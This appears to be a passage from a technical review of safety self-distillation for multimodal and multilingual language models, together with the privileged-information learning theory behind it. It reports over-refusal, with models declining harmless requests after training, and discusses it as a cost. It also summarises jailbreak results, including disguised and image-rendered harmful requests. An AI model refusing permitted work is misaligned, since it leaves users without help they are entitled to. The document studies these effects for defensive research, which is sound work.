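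For MiniCPM-o-2.6, we can base an estimate on harmful answers, so confused replies don't inflate it. Attacks on the model succeeded about 47 percentage points more often when the request was drawn as words in an image than when it was typed, so at least about 47% of requests would flip.

The formula ignores answers that turn from safe to unsafe, so it needs one change for this use. An instruction to refuse should seldom cause that, but a caption that omits the dangerous object could. Subtracting those cases gives a net flip rate, which is the model's safe-answer rate with the text minus its rate with the raw input. Developers could compute it for a set of images and captions before training. They would also need to count harmless requests that flip from an answer to a refusal.

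### A written policy as the extra context

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, give the teacher a written safety policy and the student only the request. This teacher knows the rules but has to recognise for itself how they apply to each request, which brings it closer to one that reads a transcript. A strong language model first writes requests that would violate the policy. Wu and colleagues then score each request x by

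s(x) = ℓ(student's answer) − ℓ(teacher's answer),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer. A high score means that the student finds its own answer natural and the teacher's unlikely. The score works like a flip rate for a single request, except that it measures how much the policy changes the answer and not whether the change makes it safer. With an equal training budget, choosing the highest-scoring requests instead of random ones raised the share of safe answers on one hard test set from 74% to 88%.

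The training lowered the average attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B over four test sets from 31.5% to 7.0%. Compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 94.4% to 88.8%, a small loss for a method that trains only on policy-violating requests. Harmless training examples may therefore matter less when training is brief, as it was here at 50 steps.

The untrained model still had an attack success rate of 19.3% when given the policy at the time of use, so the student ended up safer than its teacher had been at the start. One reason may be that this teacher is a moving average of the student and improves with it. But Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, report that two of their students also became safer than a frozen teacher. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same error rate, but real training can overshoot towards refusal. *Constitutional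 On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) first fine-tunes a policy-reading teacher to be safer without becoming over-cautious.

### Translation as a text rendering

A request in Javanese and its English translation have the same content, much as a recording and its transcript do. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use translation pairs to train models that initially decline harmful requests less reliably in languages other than English. The student reads only the original request, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the model, also reads the English translation and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the original language.

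Their tests measure the effects of the translation and the instruction separately. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over ten languages, on one set of harmful requests.

| What the teacher receives besides the original | Qwen-3-8B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 21.2% |
| English version | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Instruction | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The English version helped even without an instruction or label marking the request as harmful. This is good evidence for the first premise, because the teacher recognised the harm in the text and the student learned to act on it. However, the effect was more than twice as large in LLaMA-3-8B as in Qwen-3-8B, and both models did best when the teacher was also given an instruction.

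In LLaMA-3-8B, the English version alone also damaged other abilities, lowering accuracy on multilingual exam questions from 48.2% to 30.3%. With both additions, accuracy stayed at 48.2%. Qin and colleagues saw a larger drop, to 18.6%, when they gave the teacher a ready-made refusal, and suggest that the student was learning a shortcut. An English translation contains no refusal to copy, so the smaller drop needs another explanation. Exam questions also don't measure over-refusal, so the gain in safety may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

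Training used four languages, and the improvement spread to the other six. LLaMA-3-8B's attack success rate in Swahili, which was not among the four, fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen-3-8B's remained at 63.8% under the off-policy version of the method, but only 6.7 points of that were unsafe answers. The rest were invalid answers, which the test also counts as successful attacks. The model reasoned safely in English but then failed to produce a usable reply in Swahili.

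Qin and colleagues kept the teacher frozen. When they instead mixed 5% of the student's weights into the teacher at each update, Qwen-3-8B's attack success rate rose to 35.5%, worse than with no training. Mixing in weights from a student that is still learning can make a safe teacher unsafe.

### Which tokens carry the lesson

The early peak in the divergence suggests that training on just the start of each answer might be enough. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, which gave safe answers to 54.4% of harmful requests before training. Training on the first 32 tokens of each answer raised this to 80.3%. Training on the first 512 raised it to 85.1%, but training on the first 1,024 raised it to only 82.8%.

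Training on longer answers can hurt because the teacher becomes less reliable as the student's text grows. Liu, Sun and colleagues let the student write the first t tokens of an answer and the teacher finish it, and call the share of safe results the teacher rescue rate. Early in training, this rate falls steeply as t increases. The teacher becomes less likely to stop the answer, though it may still recognise the harm, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal assessment of harm stays detectable throughout an answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore train only on lengths at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of answers, and raise the length limit as the student improves.

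They also found that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the divergence, and that 71% of those tokens have nothing to do with safety. The instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions, and the student learns both. To find out which differences matter, they sorted tokens by the teacher's and student's most likely choices and trained on one type at a time:

| Tokens used for training | Tokens per answer | Safe answers |
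|---|---|---|
| Turns towards checking for risk ("check" instead of "make") | 0.45 | 89.3% |
| Risk words ("illegal", "dangerous") | 1.14 | 83.9% |
| Same first choice for teacher and student | 115.17 | 79.3% |
| Other words tied to the task | 7.13 | 79.1% |
| Turns towards refusal ("But" instead of "The") | 0.33 | 78.0% |
| Punctuation and function words | 1.79 | 75.6% |

Training on the tokens at which the teacher begins to examine the request gave the best results. Targets can therefore convey some recognition of harm if the teacher reasons in writing. But punctuation and function words alone added 21 points, so training on these supposedly irrelevant tokens also transfers some of the safety behaviour. Training on the three safety-related types together gave 91.2% safe answers with about seven tokens per answer, compared with 88.7% for OPSA with about 800. Over-refusal was 6.2%, compared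 with 10.6% for OPSA.

Converting the input to text could also cause style differences. A model may answer a typed question with a list and a spoken one in two short sentences, and a teacher that reads transcripts would then train the student to write lists as well as to refuse. Filtering tokens in this way might reduce this effect too, but Liu, Sun and colleagues tested it only on text.

### A teacher that reads the plain request

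In Adversarial Self-Distillation, the student receives a disguised harmful request, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the same request in plain words. This text-only setup is much like the proposal's, since the two copies read different forms of one request and the teacher reads the form that the model handles safely. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ensure that the teacher handles its form safely by excluding every request that it answers. The proposal could do the same by using a judge to discard images whose captions get a harmful answer.

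Before training, at least one disguise worked for each of 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B. After five rounds of training, a disguise worked for 14 of them. The method also made the model far more cautious. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it fully answered fell from 84% to 31%, even though training included harmless requests.

The student learned to refuse in general, not just to repeat one sentence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared it with a model trained on a fixed refusal as its hard target. In 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, that model produced the same text 99.7% of the time, while the student's answers were almost all different. They also measured the probability each model assigned to a set of refusals written in advance. Training on the fixed refusal made that refusal more likely and all others far less likely, whereas distillation made all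 kinds of refusal more likely. The two training methods differ in other ways, but a more closely matched pair of Llama models showed the same pattern, with much smaller differences.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the student's refusals can differ from the teacher's. Suppose both continue the same partial answer, and let K be the KL divergence between their complete continuations, which equals the expected sum of the token-by-token divergences. Then

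| P(student refuses) − P(teacher refuses) | ≤ √(K/2).

If K is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. If K is 2, they differ by at most 100 points, which is true of any two probabilities. A continuation of 200 tokens reaches a K of 2 with an average divergence of only 0.01 per token.

The proof requires only that both models use the same set of output tokens, so it also covers a student given a recording and a teacher given the transcript. It limits how far the student's behaviour can differ from the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is safe. This limit is useful only if training can make K small, which may be impossible when the student cannot recover the teacher's text from its own input.

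## The theory of learning from a teacher that sees more

Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved a limit on how far a student can end up from its teacher, but this doesn't explain why a student should learn better from a teacher with a different input. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist took up that question in 2009 with a framework they called learning using privileged information. Vapnik and Izmailov developed it further in *Learning Using Privileged Information* (2015).

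An ordinary classifier learns from pairs of an input x and a label y. In this framework it learns from triplets,

(x₁, x₁\*, y₁), …, (xₙ, xₙ\*, yₙ),

where x\* is a description of x that exists only for the training examples. In one of their examples, x is the image of a biopsy, x\* is a pathologist's report on it, and y is whether the tissue is cancerous. Reports exist for past patients, but writing one takes too long when a surgeon needs an answer during an operation. The finished classifier therefore has to work from the image alone.

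### How a report can speed up learning

Vapnik and Izmailov describe two ways to use the reports, which they call similarity control and knowledge transfer.

In similarity control, the reports indicate which examples are hard. The method builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary between two classes. If no boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the SVM gives each example a slack, a number that measures how far the example falls short of the correct side. With n training examples, the SVM must estimate n slacks as well as the boundary, so it has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov show that if an all-knowing teacher supplied the slacks of the best boundary, the student's excess error would shrink roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

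No pathologist can supply slacks, but a report that mentions abnormal cells of unclear origin marks its image as a hard case. An algorithm called SVM+ learns a boundary from the images and, at the same time, a function g that estimates the slacks from the reports. Its error satisfies

P(student errs) ≤ P( g(x\*) ≥ 0 ) + O( (h + h\*) / n ),

where h and h\* measure how flexible the two sets of functions are, and O(…) leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last term shrinks quickly. But the student also has to learn g from data, and the term containing g normally approaches its best value only at the slow rate. Vapnik and Izmailov offer it as a guess that a good teacher can choose descriptions that speed this up.

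*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) applied the idea to photographs, using image tags and boxes drawn around objects as the privileged information. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2013) showed that an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution if each training example has a suitable weight, so similarity control conveys only how much each example should count.

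Knowledge transfer can convey more. The teacher finds a rule that classifies the reports and consists of a few parts, such as how closely a report resembles a description of aggressive cell growth. For each part k, the student learns a function φₖ that estimates its value from the image. The student then classifies with the weighted sum

f(x) = Σₖ βₖ φₖ(x) + b.

Vapnik and Izmailov note that no rule based on the reports can beat the best rule based on the images, because everything in a report comes from its image. The reports still help because their language is specialised. Pixels can depict faces and buildings as well as tissue, so a rule for pixels has to be chosen from a very large set of candidates. A simple rule may be enough for the reports, and simple rules take fewer examples to learn.

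### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, combined this framework with distillation. Their method, generalized distillation, works with any kind of classifier and has three steps:

1. Train a teacher f_t to predict the labels y from the descriptions x\*.
2. Compute the teacher's soft label for each example, sᵢ = σ( f_t(xᵢ\*) / T ), where σ turns the teacher's scores into probabilities.
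3. Train a student f_s on the raw inputs x by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − λ) · ℓ( yᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ)) ) + λ · ℓ( sᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ)) ) ].

Here ℓ(s, q) = −Σₖ sₖ ln qₖ is the cross-entropy, which equals the forward KL divergence from s to q plus a term that does not depend on the student. The temperature T controls how soft the teacher's labels are. If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 98% at T = 1, it gives 73% at T = 4, so the less likely options get more weight in the labels the student learns from. The imitation weight λ sets the balance between the teacher's labels and the true labels. The student trains only on the true labels at λ = 0 and only on the teacher's at λ = 1.

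Lopez-Paz and colleagues also consider the more direct approach of predicting the description from the raw input and using that prediction when the classifier is in use. They reject it for biopsies because writing a report from an image is probably harder than detecting cancer. This argument fails for clear speech, which speech recognisers already transcribe very accurately. The reason to use distillation there is that a separate transcription step loses speed and tone of voice.

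### The risk comparison

To explain why the teacher should help, Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare the error of a student that learns alone with that of a student that learns only from the teacher (λ = 1). Let R(f) be the error rate of a rule on new inputs, with f the true rule. |F_s| and |F_t| measure the flexibility of the rules available to the student and the teacher. The comparison starts from three assumptions:

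Student alone: R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O( |F_s| / √n ) + ε_s

Teacher: R(f_t) − R(f) ≤ O( |F_t| / n ) + ε_t

Student learning from teacher: R(f_s) − R(f_t) ≤ O( |F_s| / n^α ) + ε_l, with ½ ≤ α ≤ 1

The O(…) terms are the error from having too few examples, and the ε terms are the error that would remain with unlimited data. ε_s is the gap between the true rule and the best rule the student can represent, and ε_t is the same gap for the teacher. ε_l is the gap between the teacher and the student's best imitation of it. This last gap depends partly on whether the raw input contains what the teacher reads.

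The taught student's excess error is its gap to the teacher plus the teacher's gap to the true rule. Adding the assumed limits on these two gaps, and using the fact that 1/n is never larger than 1/n^α, gives

R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O( (|F_s| + |F_t|) / n^α ) + ε_l + ε_t.

The teacher lowers the bound if this is smaller than O( |F_s| / √n ) + ε_s, which is most likely when the teacher's rule is simple, its remaining errors are small and α is well above ½.

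The number of examples needed depends heavily on the exponent. If we ignore constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes 1,000 examples at a rate of 1/n, but a million at 1/√n. With α = 0.75, halfway between those two exponents, it takes 10,000.

The advantage can also reverse as data accumulates. Suppose |F_s| is 1, |F_t| is 0.1, α is 0.75, and all the constants are 1. The student alone has no permanent error, but ε_l and ε_t total 0.02. With 100 examples, the bound is 0.10 for the student alone and about 0.055 with the teacher. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.010 alone and 0.021 with the teacher, because the fixed error of 0.02 outweighs the benefit of faster learning. Lopez-Paz and colleagues likewise expect a teacher to help most when data is scarce.

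Their derivation proves only that the last inequality follows from the assumptions. They assume that the teacher learns at the fast rate. They also argue, without proof, that α is generally above ½, on the grounds that a soft label contains more information than a hard one, so the student should need fewer labels. The comparison is also between two upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

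### Experiments in which the teacher helped and did not help

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems with 50 numerical features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. They changed what the teacher could see for each problem and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
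|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the boundary, when the labels contain errors | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| Clean features, when the student's contain random noise | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| Only the three features that matter, the same three every time | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Only the three features that matter, a different three each time | 96 | 55 | 56 |

The teacher helped a lot when the descriptions revealed something general about the rule, such as which three features to use. Clean features helped by only two points, which was not statistically significant. The noise was random, so knowing the clean values didn't help the student remove it. Even the best possible rule for the noisy features would be right only 75% of the time, so the student could not close most of the gap with the teacher.

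When the relevant features changed from example to example, the student could not represent the correct rule, because it was limited to linear rules and the correct rule was not linear in its inputs. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare this case to drawing a box around the important part of each photograph. A caption similarly names what matters in a picture, but a modern image model can represent far more complicated rules than this student could.

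They also ran three experiments on real data. In one, the teacher saw handwritten digits at their full 28 by 28 pixels, while the student saw them at 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, the teacher clearly improved the student's accuracy, and the benefit shrank as they added images. In another, the teacher predicted each of seven forces in a robot arm from the other six, and this helped a student that had different measurements.

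The remaining experiment used 50,000 small colour training photographs, only 300 of them labelled, with random noise added to the student's copies. Distillation on the 300 labelled photographs alone did not help, but the student improved significantly when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest. Developers would use a text-reading teacher in a similar way, because many images and recordings have no safe answer written for them.

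### Applying the framework to text renderings

In the proposal, x is the image or recording, x\* is its text rendering, and y is whether the model should decline. A transcript fits the framework well because it keeps the words and omits the voice and background, much as the third teacher in the table received only the features that mattered. A correct transcript of a badly garbled recording is more like the clean features that barely helped.

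The risk comparison fits less well because the teacher is already trained. Its error doesn't shrink as developers add images, so its learning term becomes a constant. Writing δ for the teacher's excess error, the bound becomes

R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O( |F_s| / n^α ) + ε_l + δ.

If MiniCPM-o-2.6 were its own teacher, δ on harmful requests would be 15.6%, its attack success rate when those requests are typed. The bound is an upper limit, so it is consistent with the students mentioned earlier that became safer than their teachers.

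True labels are often missing too. If developers make a recording from a typed request that someone has already marked as harmful, the same label applies to the recording. A captioned photograph usually has no such label, and people may disagree about borderline requests. Without labels, λ has to be 1, and training can't use true labels to correct the teacher's mistakes. Developers also can't compute R unless someone judges the answers.

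Vapnik's explanation for fast learning assumes that the teacher's rule is simple. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) notes that the original fast-learning results apply when the set of privileged rules is low-dimensional. A language model with billions of parameters is not a simple rule, although this matters less if it has already learned to recognise harmful text. The student has usually learned to refuse typed requests too, so the number of examples it needs depends on how easily training can connect its image or audio inputs to those refusals, which none of these rates describes.

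### Doubts about the original results

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that neither theory nor experiment had shown that privileged information causes the gains credited to it. They say the theoretical work either assumes that knowledge passes from teacher to student or proves it only for very simple models. They describe the assumption that soft labels speed up learning as strong and hard to satisfy in general.

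They then repeated the experiments of Lopez-Paz and colleagues with more data or longer training. In the problem with incorrect labels, the teacher raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 examples, but with 2,000 examples the student reached 95% without it. In the problem with three relevant features, the advantage fell from 12 points with 200 examples to one point with 2,000, and disappeared with 5,000. These results agree with the theory's prediction that teachers help most when data is scarce. For the handwritten digits, the gain appeared after the original 50 passes through the data but vanished when all the models trained for longer.

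The robot-arm result was the weakest. The original code divided the teacher's finished predictions by the temperature, so a high temperature pushed every target towards zero. The student performed best when Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero, so the improvement came from the targets' small size rather than from what the teacher saw.

They also tested generalized distillation on four larger datasets, with small neural networks and ten runs each. The privileged information helped the teacher in every case, but the student gained almost nothing. In predicting purchases, for example, the privileged information was whether a shopper had clicked on an item or put it in the basket. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100, the teacher scored 73.2, the student alone 63.1 and the student with the teacher 62.9. The student's largest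 gain from the teacher on any of the four datasets was 0.04 points.

These results are a weaker objection to the proposal than they may seem, because the student had tens or hundreds of thousands of true labels and so had little need for a teacher's estimates. The shopper's earlier data also didn't contain the future click, whereas audio usually contains the words in its transcript. The failed replications show how easily researchers can attribute a gain to the teacher's extra information when it has another cause. This problem has since reappeared with language models.

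### Wrong and missing solutions in language-model training

The usual test on language models is on-policy self-distillation on maths problems, with the worked solution as the teacher's privileged information. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and told it that this text was neither a solution nor a hint. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the correct solutions and to 55.8% with solutions to other problems.

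They tried more kinds of context with Qwen3-4B. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent on three competitions.

| What the teacher reads besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| Its correct solution | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| One algebra solution, used throughout | 35.8 | 31.9 | 17.7 |
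| The same solution with an error in it | 36.0 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 20.2 | 8.7 |
| Only the correct final answer | 18.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Giving the teacher a single irrelevant solution with a mistake in it worked better than giving it the right solution to every problem. The teacher does not have to know the answer, but the context still matters, since physics solutions and the trivial sum made the student worse. Ichihara and colleagues think that a substantial worked solution changes how the teacher reasons. The collapse in the last row is hard to explain this way, because a teacher that knows no more than the student should change the student very little. Something else in the training procedure probably affects these scores, and each condition had only one training run.

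Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B. The student's average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solutions and to 67.6% when it saw mismatched ones. They also tried a teacher in thinking mode, which reasoned at length before answering, while the student answered directly. The student then reached 59.4% when the teacher had the solution and 60.3% when it didn't. After training on science questions instead, the student averaged 60.7% and 60.8%, respectively, across three science tests and one maths test.

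The pattern was less consistent in smaller models. Giving a thinking teacher the correct solution improved Qwen3-1.7B's results on two of three maths competitions after training on maths, but worsened them on all three science tests after training on science. These results also came from single training runs.

To locate the source of the teacher's influence, Shrestha and Tessier split the difference between teacher and student into two parts. If T is the teacher's probability for a token with the solution, N its probability without it, and S the student's, then

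ln T − ln S = (ln T − ln N) + (ln N − ln S).

The first bracket is the effect of the solution, and the second is everything else. In Qwen3-8B with a thinking teacher, the changes in the student's predictions matched the second bracket more closely than the first. But solutions and problems from elsewhere in the dataset reproduced much of both patterns, so the measurement can't establish which bracket caused the improvement.

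Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found more value in the correct solution. They wrote six versions of the extra text for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete record of the reasoning, and compared their effects with that of a thinking teacher that had no extra text. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution and by 3.1 points when it saw a polished one. This 1.3-point difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for comparing six versions. In SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version had left the model worse than it was before training.

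Unlike Ichihara and colleagues, they also found that swapping in another problem's solution lowered accuracy, by about two points in two comparisons. Their teacher and student both used different modes from those in the table above, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Qwen3-1.7B improved most on problems that it never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when it reasoned first. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making an existing ability easier to use.

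Giving a teacher more detail does not reliably make it a better teacher. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with short hints, such as the name of a method or the type of problem. The best hints beat full solutions by 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, but full solutions were slightly better for Qwen3-1.7B. Full solutions produced the largest KL divergence between teacher and student at all three sizes. A large divergence before training is therefore a poor guide to how much a text rendering will help. The net flip rate, which counts changes in the safety of answers, is likely to be a better guide.

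### The same doubt applied to refusals

When a model learns from a copy of itself that reads transcripts, the teacher and student start out identical, so any initial difference in their behaviour comes from replacing the recording with text. The text may make the request clearer to the teacher, but it also changes the form of the input, which may make the teacher more cautious in general. If the student refuses more spoken requests after training, that general caution may explain part of the improvement.

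In mathematics, a teacher that only encourages careful reasoning will raise scores generally, because careful reasoning helps with almost every problem. Safety differs because harmful and harmless requests need opposite answers. A teacher that encouraged refusal regardless of the request would make the student refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The content of the rendering therefore has to matter more for safety than the content of the solutions did for maths.

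Developers could measure how much the details of the harmful requests matter by pairing each harmful recording with the transcript of a different harmful request and leaving the harmless pairs unchanged. If the student does as well as it does with the right transcripts, the details add nothing. A stricter comparison would replace the transcript with the recording itself and a note that the request is harmful, like the instruction Fu and colleagues used. If that worked equally well, the transcript would be contributing no more than a label. It would still be useful for recordings that nobody has labelled, as the teacher's soft labels were for the unlabelled photographs.

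## When the text tells the teacher what the student cannot perceive

The proposal's second premise is that the student can recover from the raw input what the teacher reads. This is most likely to fail with captions, because the caption writer may have known things that the photograph doesn't show.

Suppose a user photographs an unlabelled bottle and asks whether the contents are safe to drink. The caption names the contents, so the teacher can distinguish bleach from water, but the student receives the same image either way. Training on such pairs cannot teach the student to tell the two apart. It still changes how the student answers, and the mathematics of KL divergence shows in which direction.

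### The part of the loss that no student can remove

Let P(r | x) be the probability that an image or recording x comes with the text r. Let P_r(a) be the probability that the teacher gives the next token a after reading r, and S(a) the probability that the student gives it. The student's probabilities can depend on x but not on r. With forward KL, the average loss for x is

L = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_a P_r(a) · ln( P_r(a) / S(a) ).

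Now define an average teacher, which mixes the teacher's probabilities over all the texts that could accompany x:

P̄(a) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P_r(a).

Multiplying and dividing the fraction inside the logarithm by P̄(a) splits the logarithm in two:

ln( P_r(a) / S(a) ) = ln( P_r(a) / P̄(a) ) + ln( P̄(a) / S(a) ).

The second part doesn't contain r, so averaging it over the texts simply replaces P_r with P̄. The loss becomes

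L = KL( P̄ ‖ S ) + Σ_r P(r | x) · KL( P_r ‖ P̄ ).

The first term is the student's distance from the average teacher, and training can in principle bring it to zero. The second is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's answer and the text given x, which measures how much the text helps predict the answer once x is known. It doesn't depend on S, so a larger student or longer training cannot reduce it.

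*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for on-policy self-distillation, where the same split applies at every token of the student's answer. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the same optimum and adds that the best student is at least as uncertain as its teacher is on average. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows that the average teacher remains the target even for a student too limited to match it.

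The second term is zero if x determines the text, or if the possible texts differ only in ways that don't affect the teacher's answer, such as the photographer's name. A correct transcript of clear speech is close to the first case, because the audio determines nearly everything in it except spelling and punctuation.

If the bottle has a legible label but the student misreads it, the loss belongs to the first term instead, and a better image encoder or more training could remove it. The same applies to the models that recognised pictures of objects less well than the objects' names.

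### The unlabelled bottle in numbers

Say that one bottle in five holds bleach, and that the teacher refuses to call the contents drinkable 95% of the time when the caption mentions bleach and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The average teacher then refuses with probability

0.2 · 0.95 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.23,

and the best student refuses 23% of the time for every bottle. If we treat the answer as a single choice between refusing and helping, the remaining loss is the weighted average of two divergences, 1.21 for bleach and 0.12 for the other bottles. It comes to about 0.34 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.

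The table shows what happens with 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show bleach.

| | Bleach questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, reading the caption | 10 | 40 |
| Best student, sampling its answers | 154 | 184 |
| Best student, always taking its likeliest answer | 200 | 0 |
| A model that always refuses | 0 | 800 |

When the student samples its answers, it makes far more mistakes of both kinds than its teacher. If it always picks its most likely answer, it never refuses, because helping has a probability of 77%. The limit that Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved is of little use here. For a bleach bottle, where the divergence is 1.21, it allows the student's and teacher's refusal rates to differ by up to 78 percentage points, and they differ by 72.

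Reverse KL gives a less cautious student. The best student's probabilities are then a weighted geometric mean of the teacher's, rescaled to add up to 1, instead of the ordinary mean. With the same numbers, this student refuses about 15% of the time, because reverse KL penalises it heavily for refusing when the teacher almost never would, as is the case for four bottles in five.

Neither figure reflects how bad each mistake is. Suppose telling someone to drink bleach is more than four times as bad as refusing a harmless question. The student should then refuse every time, because a 20% chance of the worse mistake outweighs an 80% chance of the milder one. Imitating this teacher can't produce that policy, since the student only learns how often the teacher refuses on average.

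A still better answer would be that nobody can tell from the photograph what the bottle contains, and that the user shouldn't drink from an unlabelled bottle. A teacher that knows the contents has little reason to write this. If it rarely gives this answer for either kind of bottle, the average teacher rarely gives it either, and the student doesn't learn the most sensible response available to it.

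### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

Feng and colleagues constructed an example in which the teacher always succeeds but the student learns nothing from it. The task is to write T digits that are either all zeros or all ones. The student picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about one time in 500 for ten digits.

The teacher may look at the student's complete string, including the part after the position it is scoring. It recommends the string's last digit at every position. If the teacher writes a string itself by this rule, all the digits match. But when the student is at an earlier position, its last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever it has written so far. Averaged over these possibilities, the teacher recommends each digit half the time. The student already chooses each digit half the time, so distillation leaves it unchanged.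 The mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per token, and makes up the entire loss.

The student could have solved this task without the hidden digit by picking a digit at random and repeating it. Off-policy distillation would have taught it to do this, because the teacher's own strings contain only matching digits. The example shows that a teacher's success rate doesn't by itself guarantee that on-policy training will teach the student a skill, even one the student could learn.

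Feng and colleagues also prove a condition under which the student still gets some benefit. Roughly, the teacher's recommendations must improve the student's chances of success on average over everything the hidden information could be. For a student that begins by helping with every bottle, refusing 23% of the time may be better on average if bleach is dangerous enough. The student has then learned some general caution about unlabelled bottles.

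### Features that both channels share

If the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to the student's results, developers need a better one. In *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022) call a feature decisive if it helps determine the correct label. They proposed using γ, the fraction of all decisive features that are present in both input channels, and hypothesised that distillation between channels works better the larger γ is.

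Xue and colleagues tested this first on artificial data. They drew random numbers as features, computed each label from a weighted sum of some of them (the decisive features), and varied how much the teacher's features overlapped with the student's. Both were simple linear classifiers with 200 training examples. As the overlap increased from none to complete, the teacher's accuracy barely changed, but the student's accuracy gain from the teacher rose from roughly zero to 2.1 percentage points. In a second series of tests, they gave the teacher more and more decisive features that the student lacked. The teacher became more accurate, but the student did slightly worse.

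In a third experiment, they compared an ordinary teacher with one that received only the shared features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of decisive features in both channels | Ordinary teacher | Restricted teacher | Student alone | Student of ordinary teacher | Student of restricted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.7 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
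| 75% | 89.7 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.7 |

The restricted teacher was 10 to 25 points less accurate than the ordinary one but produced the better student each time. The average-teacher result suggests that this happens because features the student lacks cause variation in the ordinary teacher's targets that is effectively random for the student, and 200 examples are too few for this noise to cancel out. If so, the restricted teacher's advantage should shrink as the number of examples grows.

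The effect was also small on real data. In one test, the teacher received depth images of rooms, the student received colour photographs, and both labelled every part of the scene. The student scored 46.4 without a teacher and 46.9 with an ordinary one. It scored 47.9 with a teacher that handled both kinds of image with the same weights, although that teacher was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one.

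In another test, the teacher's input was emotional speech and the student's was the speakers' faces. Keeping only the teacher's most widely shared features raised the student's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.3%, while removing those features lowered it to 42.7%. Removing features at random lowered it to 64.8%, so some of the drop to 42.7% probably comes from general damage to the teacher. Xue and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis, but the proof covers only linear two-class problems and bounds only the loss on the training examples.

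The hypothesis implies that developers should judge a caption by the information it shares with the image, even if a fuller caption would make the teacher safer. Leaving out bleach that the image doesn't show makes the teacher worse at spotting dangerous bottles, but it lets the student perceive the reasons for the teacher's responses.

### The imitation gap

Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier, and Robert and Qader (2026) review three of their results in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. In *Learning by Cheating*, one program first learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene. A second program, which had only a camera, then learned by imitating the first. This worked because the camera image shows most of the layout the first program was given.

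Weihs and colleagues proved that a student can learn a poor policy when its teacher acts on information the student can't observe, because the student learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over that information. They called the shortfall the imitation gap. In RMA, a robot-control method, the student learns to estimate the hidden information from its own recent history.

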